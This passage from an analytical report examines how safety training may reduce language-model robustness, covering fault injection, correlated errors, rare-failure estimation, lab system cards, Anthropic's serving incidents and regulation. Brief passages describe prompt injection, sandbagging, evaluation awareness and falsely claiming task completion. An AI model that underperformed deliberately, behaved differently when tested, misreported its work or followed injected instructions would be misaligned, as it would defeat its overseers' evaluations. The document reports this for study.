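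They tested the method on AlexNet, a small image network, using a set of handwritten digits. When they flipped bits, the protected network lost at most 2% of its accuracy. When they instead protected the 1% of weights with the largest values, accuracy fell below 30%. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because their published procedure flips bits in the same weights that their method ranks as critical. The ranking also comes from an undamaged network, so it could miss idle backups, as Li and Kim's importance score could.

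Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *RAPID-DNN*, came closer to turning a lost margin into a cost. They injected faults into five image networks layer by layer and used the results to decide which of two kinds of chip should run each layer. Their plan reduced the expected loss of accuracy by 37% on average compared with a plan that ignored faults, but it took 2.4% longer and used 3.3% more energy. The extra time and energy are a restoration cost, although they depend on the fault rates that Debnath and colleagues chose.

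For language models, *ReaLM* (2025) describes hardware that detects calculation errors and corrects those that matter. In one test, errors raised a model's perplexity by 18.5 without this protection and by 0.3 with it. The protection required 1.4% more chip area and 1.8% more power. If safety training had made a model more sensitive to such errors, restoring its lost margin might therefore take only a little more chip area and power.

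Copied weights, like a second copy of a program, don't help when the network gets a question wrong without a fault. For those errors, the developer needs a separate safeguard, such as another model, an automated checker or a human reviewer. These cost more, but they can catch failures whatever the cause.

Developers can divide a budget among such safeguards, as engineers do with pumps and sensors. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) gives an example in which five AI agents work in sequence on a job and share 12,000 output tokens. The best plan gives more tokens to the agents that need more to become reliable, and it does better than an equal split. The paper assumes how each agent's reliability grows with its tokens, which a developer would have to measure.

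*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested redundancy with real models. Three models read web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard codes for nine substances, ten times each. The final answer contained every code that a majority of the models reported. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 attempts, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 7 in 87, and a small Qwen model made 30 in 90. The majority vote was wrong once in 90, so it protected the system from its weakest model but did no better than GPT-5-mini alone.

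The program that combines the answers can fail too. If it fails with probability $\theta_V$, and at least two of the three models fail with probability $\Phi$, the whole system fails with probability

$$\theta_{\text{sys}} = \theta_V + (1-\theta_V)\,\Phi$$

Adding more models cannot bring this below $\theta_V$. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated that if the combining step failed 5% of the time, the system would fail between 8.3% and 10.8% of the time, about the same as Gemini alone. They suggest, but did not test, sending disagreements to a human reviewer, whose failure rate would also need to be measured.

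### Different models, same mistakes

Using models from several companies may not prevent shared failures. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared errors in the records of two public leaderboards. On one of them, which covers 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had guessed at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

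Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a modern version of Knight and Leveson's experiment in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages and discarded the programs that failed a few basic tests. On average, a single remaining program was fully correct 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five was correct 91% of the time. Voting therefore removed about a quarter of the failures, but this was only 44% of the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting gave 24% of that improvement. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

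The problem also affects models that act as checkers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better, and measured the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between their errors. They converted this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

The errors of ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

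Accuracy matters as well as independence. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, which made different mistakes but also more of them. The group was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models.

A vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote can't show which one. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o and two models from other companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical between human forecasters. Those are older models, and the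 comparison doesn't show how often a human reviewer would make the same mistakes as a model.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proved that if every pair of models has the same correlation, the error rate approaches a floor as the group grows, and that floor may be above zero. The same reasoning applies to safety techniques. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that combining techniques gives no extra protection if they all fail in the same situations. A weaker technique that fails in different situations can be worth more than a stronger one that duplicates the existing protection.

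A developer who wants to restore a lost margin therefore needs to test the check on the extra failures that safety training caused. A check might catch 5% of all failures but almost none of those 3,600. That would still bring the total back down, but leave users whose tasks involve rounded weights or corrupted context worse off than before safety training. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that coming from a different company is weak evidence of a check's independence, and recommends measuring the correlation again after every model update. The cost of restoring the margin can therefore change even if the safety-trained model stays the same.

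### Failures too rare to count

The failures in the example happen at least once in a hundred tasks, but severe failures may be far rarer and still happen regularly in a widely used model. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of queries by the probability that each one fails. In the example, a failure with a probability of one in a million would happen about ten times a month. The paper also reports that comparisons between models changed with the definition of failure, so the developer should fix a definition before testing either checkpoint.

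Asking a model a question once reveals little about rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

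To avoid sampling so many replies, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the alteration. If $p(x)$ is the original model's probability of giving reply $x$ and $q(x)$ is the altered model's, the estimate from $k$ replies is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful reply that the alteration made 1,000 times more likely counts as a thousandth of a harmful reply. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

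In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to predict which failures would appear only after many more queries. They estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, fitted a line to the ten most dangerous queries, and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that the test queries resemble those the deployed model will receive.

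Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They divided a rare event into a chain of more common steps, much as nine one-in-ten chances in a row make one in a billion. They also argued that an estimate's score should depend on how much harm an error would do. If missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, a method that tends to overestimate may be preferable to a more accurate one. So far they have tested this only on very small models, with one to four layers.

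In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI predicted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after a model's release, then compared the predictions with actual use. To make the predictions, they took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, while the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulation and the real system, such as how the model's tools behaved.

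These methods are useful for finding dangers, but most are too imprecise for measuring a hidden loss, which depends on the difference between two checkpoints. In the example, rounding raises the failure rate by a factor of only 1.3, which is too small a change to detect with estimates that may be wrong by a factor of two. Errors that affect both checkpoints equally would cancel out, but safety training may make the errors differ. Angell and colleagues' method, for instance, weakens the model's tendency to refuse, and safety training deliberately changes that tendency.

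Replaying real conversations with injected faults might be the most practical way to measure failures that are not extremely rare. The conversations would provide a realistic mix of tasks, and the developer could compare both checkpoints under each fault. Williams and colleagues did not inject faults, and their preregistered threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour was about three cases in 100,000 replies, so this approach would still miss much rarer failures.

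### Harms that resist a price

Suppose the model could also fail in a way that does $100 million of damage, and safety training raises the chance of this by between one in a trillion and one in a billion on each task with a fault. With 510,000 such tasks a month, the expected cost of the increase is between $51 and $51,000 a month. Even at the higher figure, the extra risk would produce one such failure about every 160 years, so the developer's records would not narrow the range.

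A range may still be enough to make a decision. Adding the $18,000 for ordinary failures gives a hidden loss of between about $18,000 and $69,000 a month. If removing it costs $10,000, the developer should pay, because even the low end of the range is more than that. If removing it costs $40,000, the decision depends on a probability that nobody can measure, and a single average would hide this.

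Such ranges can be wide. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated failure rates of 0.05% to 3.6% for the best model alone and 3.6% to 6.2% for the three models voting. These ranges treat every attempt as separate evidence, but the attempts covered only nine substances. When the researchers counted each substance once, the ranges widened to 0.4% to 34% for the best model and 5% to 41% for the vote, and overlapped too much to show which system was more reliable.

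For severe harms, a developer or regulator could set a limit instead of a price, such as a failure rate of at most 2% when the weights are rounded. The safety-trained model in the example fails 2.6% of tasks under rounding, so the developer would have to restore the margin before using it. Applying the limit doesn't require knowing how many tasks rounding affects or putting a price on a severe failure. The cost of meeting the limit is the cost of restoring the margin.

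Someone still has to choose the limit, and meeting a strict one could cost more than the harm it prevents. A limit of one severe failure in a billion tasks would also be almost impossible to check by ordinary testing, so the developer could instead set a limit on the margin, such as how many attention heads must fail before the model starts giving wrong answers. A limit on the margin is much easier to test, but it protects people only if a larger margin makes severe failures less likely.

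The cost also depends on whose losses are counted. If a failure costs the user $5 but the developer only a 50-cent refund, the developer's hidden loss is $1,800 a month. The $10,000 check then no longer looks worthwhile to the developer, although users would still lose the rest of the $18,000.

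## Do labs' published reports capture these losses?

To measure a hidden loss, a developer needs matched checkpoints tested with and without faults. Large developers already have some of this material. At least one keeps versions of its models without safety training and has learned from faults in its own service what can go wrong after release. Outsiders learn about this mainly from system cards, also called model cards, which developers publish with a new model to describe it and the tests they ran.

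### Versions without safety training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards. Anthropic also saves snapshots of a model at various points in training, and it gives outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. An evaluator with both has something close to matched checkpoints. But the card's results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise, so readers can't calculate the alignment tax by subtracting one of its ordinary capability scores from another.

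Fable and Mythos have identical weights, although Anthropic describes Fable as having safeguards and Mythos as having none. Fable has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for approved users. Mythos 5.1 still refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, which would be very unlikely without safety training. Comparing the two would therefore measure losses from the extra safeguards, not from safety training. The same is true of the newer pair, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as one underlying model.

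Anthropic does publish some results for helpful-only versions of its models, including scores on a test of how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that a helpful-only variant of that model did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Those results compare different models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 comes closer to a matched comparison because it reports results on these campaigns for both the helpful-only and fully trained versions.

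Even so, an influence campaign is a poor test of the tax. The fully trained model is supposed to refuse, so a lower score may mean that the safety training worked, not that the model lost an ability. Anthropic also judged Mythos 5.1's results on this test inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated, meaning that models score too close to the top for it to separate them. A harder test made up of harmless tasks would avoid both problems.

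Despite its name, the helpful-only Opus 5.5 may also have had some safety training, since Anthropic describes it as having "reduced safety training". If so, comparing it with the final model would show the effect of only part of the final model's safety training.

Anthropic has already run some tests on several versions of one model. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the model card's description of a check for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs badly. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests from four versions of the model (two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot and a helpful-only one) and used another model to check them for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. Anthropic pooled the versions because it was looking for sandbagging. Sorting similar transcripts by version and scoring them for correct answers would give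 a rough picture of how ability changed during training.

A developer could publish a helpful-only model's scores on ordinary mathematics and coding tests without releasing the model itself. It has good reason to withhold the model, which would also help with dangerous requests. Repeating the tests with rounded weights on both the helpful-only and released versions would complete the set of four scores needed to look for a hidden loss.

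### What the cards measure

The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and about 40 of those pages cover capabilities. Several of its other tests relate to robustness but do not directly measure a hidden loss.

Prompt injection tests come closest to testing a model on corrupted input. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or file, and the evaluator checks whether an AI agent that reads it follows them. Mythos 5.1 was more robust than any earlier Anthropic model on an outside benchmark of these attacks. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in its card, although Anthropic warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. These tests only measure resistance to attack, so a model that does well on them might still draw confident conclusions from a document with half its lines missing.

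The cards also contain some evidence about calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model that is 70% sure of each of a hundred answers should get about 70 of them right. When asked factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

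A net score can hide a large change in reliability. Suppose one model gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 30, while another gets 65 right and 16 wrong and declines 19. If the score is right answers minus wrong ones, the models score 50 and 49. But the second model makes 60% more errors, which matters a great deal to a user who can't check the answers.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a more qualitative finding about Mythos 5.2. Expert teams used the model on difficult biology projects, and Anthropic concluded that it was poorly calibrated about how novel an idea was and which technical details mattered. The teams also had significant trouble with the software around the model, which Anthropic did not necessarily attribute to the model's own ability.

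The table lists seven measurements that would help find a hidden loss, alongside these and other results from Anthropic's cards. For two of the measurements, it relies only on the contents list of the Fable 5.1 card. If that list has no heading for a measurement, the card could still report the result under another heading, or Anthropic could have run the test without reporting it.

| Measurement | Closest evidence in Anthropic's cards | Limitation |
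|---|---|---|
| Capability before and after safety training | Influence campaigns run by helpful-only versions | Refusals lower the score |
| Serving changes, such as rounded weights | Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions used on claude.ai | Changes the instructions, not the computation |
| Corrupted context or tool output | Prompt injection tests | Covers attacks, not accidental damage |
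| Safety after further fine-tuning | No heading in the Fable 5.1 contents list names it | |
| Calibration | How often Mythos 5.1 answers, errs or declines | Doesn't compare stated confidence with accuracy |
| Error recovery | Mythos 5.1 falsely claims to have finished a task less often than earlier models | Doesn't show how often it repairs a mistake |
| Internal redundancy | The Fable 5.1 contents list includes "white-box analyses of model internals" | The heading doesn't mention disabling components |

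In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it monitors the model for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools, "with significant compute cost". This expense is part of the alignment tax even though it doesn't lower any benchmark score. OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If a company relies on a monitor to catch what training misses, it has less protection when a model is harder to monitor, and a capability test would not show this loss of protection either.

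In its summary of Astra's safety results, OpenAI describes a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A task set that large would suit fault injection well, because OpenAI could rerun it with garbled files or rounded weights. However, OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limit on its alignment results. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and a strangely damaged file might help it recognise one.

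Google splits its reporting between model cards and separate safety reports. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is meant to give "essential information", including known limitations and safety performance, and Google may update it later. Google DeepMind's frontier safety page refers readers to the safety reports for the full results. Counting only the tests in a model card will therefore underestimate what Google has published.

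Reporting by developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, has varied widely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven companies' reporting on their leading models. For biological and chemical risks, it rated the level of detail as high for Claude 4 Opus, with more than ten evaluations, and moderate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The entry for DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, was "None". This comparison is more than a year old and covers dangerous abilities, not robustness. But open-weight models are also the easiest for outsiders to test. Anyone with enough computing power can round their weights or disable their attention heads, while outsiders would need Anthropic's help to do this to Claude.

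### Three faults in the summer of 2025

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse without changing the model's weights. Anthropic's unusually detailed account is the best public example of ordinary tests missing a real loss of quality. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes parts of the account, including the company's assurance that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load and that bugs alone were responsible.

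The earliest was a routing error. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, a summary of Anthropic's account, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going on 5 August to servers set up for much longer texts, of up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of requests, but the problem grew after Anthropic changed how it shared work among its servers on 29 August. InfoQ (2025), a trade publication, reports that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected in the worst hour, on 31 August.

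The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's later messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. On Google's cloud service, the error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests.

*A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that on 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and errors in code. The problem lasted until 28 August for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

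At about the same time, a code change exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The bug affected approximate top-k, a fast way of finding the most probable next tokens, so the server could choose from the wrong tokens even when the model had computed its probabilities correctly. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic fixed the corrupted output after eight days and the routing error after 30. It announced in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September that it had found the causes and put fixes in place, and it closed the incident on 17 September. The corrected routing had reached every platform by 18 September.

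The search was slow partly because each fault had different symptoms, at different rates, on different hardware, so users' complaints "didn't point to any single cause". Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and a test on one would not reveal a compiler bug on another. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, which made it harder to find and reproduce bad answers.

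Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline that users were reporting. One reason the company gave was that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

### How recovery can hide a fault

Suppose a model scores $A$ on a benchmark when nothing is wrong. A fault then strikes a share $q$ of the tasks at random, and ruins the answer unless the model notices the mistake and corrects it, which it does with probability $r$. The score becomes

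$$A\,[1 - q(1-r)]$$

With invented values of $A$ = 80% and $r$ = 90%, a fault that affects 16% of tasks lowers the score only to 78.7%. If the model never recovered, the score would fall to 67.2%, which would be easy to notice. On a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, chance can move a score of 80% by about 2.5 points in either direction, so a drop of 1.3 points looks like noise. When the fault affects only 0.8% of tasks, as the routing error did at first, the score falls by less than a tenth of a point.

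Users can be much worse off than the benchmark suggests. A benchmark spreads the fault thinly over many separate tasks, but with sticky routing, which keeps sending a user's requests to the same servers, one person may encounter it in every reply. Even if the model independently corrects 90% of its mistakes, a conversation with a mistake in each of ten replies has only a 35% chance of ending with all of them corrected.

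Benchmark scores also leave out the extra time and tokens an agent spends recovering from its mistakes. An agent that writes faulty code, notices the error and fixes it gets the same score as one that was right the first time. Recording the number of retries along with the final result would reveal some faults sooner.

For the same reason, a drop in the ability to recover can go unnoticed. If safety training lowered $r$ from 90% to 70% without changing $A$, both versions would still score 80% in ordinary tests. With a fault in 16% of tasks, they would score 78.7% and 76.2%, which are still hard to tell apart. If the developer injected the fault into every task, they would score 72% and 56%.

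Anthropic's account gives no evidence that safety training caused these faults or affected how well Claude handled them. The recovery it describes is probably error recovery, not self-repair. But developers could use similar faults as a realistic test. They could insert an unlikely token into an answer every few hundred words, as the misconfigured servers did, and count how often each of two matched checkpoints corrects the mistake.

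### Evaluations missed a decline again in 2026

Anthropic's remedies in 2025 included a test for unexpected characters in the output, which would catch a repeat of one fault. The next decline had other causes. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in Anthropic's products. The model's weights were again unaffected, and at first neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' own use of the product reproduced the problems.

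In one change, Anthropic knowingly accepted slightly worse results in its tests in return for much shorter waits. On 4 March, it lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. In this case the tests did measure the loss, but the company misjudged how much its customers would mind.

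The 26 March change was closer to a fault in the sense used here. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it took each step. Anthropic meant to clear this reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and it became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

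The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and internal use. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. A test that removed parts of a model's earlier reasoning would have measured how well the model performs without them, even if no one had expected this bug.

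On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep final answers under 100 words and text between tool calls under 25 words. Weeks of testing had found no harm. After the complaints, the company ran more evaluations, removing one line of its instructions at a time to see what each did. One evaluation, which the earlier testing had not included, showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

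Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, release riskier changes gradually, and have more employees use exactly the version that customers get. These measures should catch more faults before they spread, but they compare a product before and after a software change, so they would not show whether safety training had made the model less robust.

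A model's reliability may also depend on how it is served. Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. The extra speed need not come from rounding or any other shortcut that affects the answers, but a customer can be sure the two modes are equally reliable only if someone has tested both.

### What outside reviewers found

Outside reviewers have mostly examined dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, so their reports contain little about robustness. They do show how much an outsider can check. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested Opus 5.5 before its release, with ten business days of API access and five tasks. It looked at whether the model would speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment. METR drafted the summary in the system card and approved the final text after Anthropic had the chance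 to edit it. An API lets a tester send prompts and read the replies, which is enough to test garbled documents but not to disable attention heads or round the weights.

METR has sometimes seen much more than the public. To review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted text, and found the evidence generally clear. METR (2026) was more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, finding that its conclusion was not adequately supported, partly because the section relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions. METR added in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the section depended substantially on unpublished evidence, and that METR had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

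Some redactions are trivial and others are crucial, and readers can't tell which without a statement about what was withheld. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their own companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* includes a statement that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the four had withheld anything important to the report's conclusions.

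Redactions mattered more in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore can't check most of the evidence behind the estimate.

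Other critics have complained that companies describe tests without giving the results. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz found many such tests in Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro and several in Anthropic's much longer card. In *GPT 5.5*, he called OpenAI's card for that model stingy by comparison. These are one commentator's judgements, and a longer card is not necessarily better.

An expert quoted by Fortune after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro raised a problem closer to robustness. Google releases versions of its models fine-tuned for fields such as coding or cybersecurity, and the expert worried about how results for these versions are reported, because they can behave very differently from the original model. According to the same article, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Concentrating on frontier models is reasonable when looking for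 new and dangerous abilities, but it works badly for robustness, because the cheaper, compressed and specialised versions are the ones whose weights have changed most since anyone tested them.

Companies also have less reason to keep a hidden loss secret than most of what they withhold. Suppose a company published how many more points its model loses than the helpful-only version when both run on rounded weights. Competitors would learn little about how to build a better model, though they might learn something about how the company compresses its models. The measurement also doesn't require users' conversations. Details of which faults weaken refusals could help an attacker, so a company might sensibly publish the size of the loss and show the details only to an outside evaluator.

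## What do regulators require now, and what could they ask for?

No law that applies in December 2026 requires a company to measure how much robustness a model loses through safety training, or to publish the result. Four sets of rules come closest to doing so.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 | Must a company disclose a loss caused by safety training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, only the finished system's robustness |
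| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | In use, but voluntary | To the EU's AI Office, if the company knows that the loss weakens a safeguard against a systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | In force since January 2026 | Not as such |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not as such |

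### The redundancy clause in the EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if it is used for a purpose the Act lists, such as screening job applicants. A general chatbot usually falls outside both groups. Article 15 therefore affects a language model mainly when someone builds it into a high-risk system.

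The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether inside the system or in its surroundings. That is broad enough to include rounding errors and garbled documents. Robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", including backup or fail-safe plans, so redundancy is optional. *Recital 75*, an explanatory part of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the example of a mechanism that safely stops the system when something abnormal happens. A provider could therefore comply with a system that has no spare capacity but reliably shuts down, as the Swedish railway signals did when their two programs disagreed.

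Article 15 requires providers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires those instructions to also state the level of robustness for which the provider tested the system and any known circumstances that could affect it. Both requirements apply to the finished system. In the invented example where disabling an attention head lowered one checkpoint's score to 76 and the safety-trained one's to 65, a provider would report at most the 65, so readers of the instructions could not tell that the figure had once been 76 or why it fell.

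Providers will probably have to collect some of the relevant data anyway. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists recorded tests of the system under difficult or imperfect conditions. Running the same tests on a version without safety training would provide the missing comparison.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of these standards, on quality management. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness, which could include fault injection.

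A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model may know little about how that model behaves when damaged. The amended Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the model's supplier and the provider of the high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. If a company turns another firm's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell it about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Because the duty to disclose covers only known failure modes, it gives a company little reason to look for others.

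### The Code of Practice

Separate rules in the AI Act have applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission could begin enforcing them from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers may show that they comply by following the Code of Practice or in some other way. The Code's safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

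*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists "lack of performance reliability" among the possible sources of such risk. Signatories must also make their safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning. The Code has no matching requirement for accidental damage to safeguards, although rounding a model's weights can weaken refusals without any attacker.

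The Code requires a "safety margin". A signatory decides in advance how much risk is acceptable and then leaves room for error, for instance in case its tests missed an ability or someone gets around a safeguard. This is different from a robustness margin, because a developer could leave a large safety margin while its model's refusals depended on a few attention heads. Measuring how much damage the refusals survive would help the developer decide how large the safety margin should be.

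The Code comes closest to covering hidden robustness losses in its requirements for the Model Report, which signatories send to the AI Office before release. The report must describe the limitations of each safeguard. Samwald and colleagues give the example of a side effect of safety training, where training on examples of bad behaviour makes later bad behaviour harder to detect. A developer that knew its safety training had made refusals fail more often under rounding would struggle to justify leaving that out. A loss that affected only arithmetic or summaries would probably not have to be reported, because it would not create a systemic risk. The public might not see either kind of loss, since companies publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

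A developer can also avoid some of the scrutiny if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, on the reasoning that a less capable model is less dangerous. But a less capable model with fragile refusals could be more dangerous once someone compresses it. The Code also excludes models with known differences that could materially increase the risk, but a developer wouldn't know about a loss that nobody has tested for. If the model qualifies for every relevant risk, the developer does not have to publish a summary or give outside evaluators access after release.

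### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover frontier models, defined as those trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and that a similar Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It requires all frontier developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and, normally, to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

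New York's law has the same main parts but a shorter deadline. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, and the state's public records law does not cover those reports. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on 17 November the attorney general announced a team to enforce the law.

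Neither law has a separate reporting item for tolerance of faults. The RAISE Act defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A model that makes twice as many mistakes when its weights are rounded falls far below this threshold, even if the mistakes cost its users millions in total. SB 53 provides one indirect route to disclosure because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could break the law by saying that its model refuses weapons requests when it knew that those refusals failed in the compressed version it sells.

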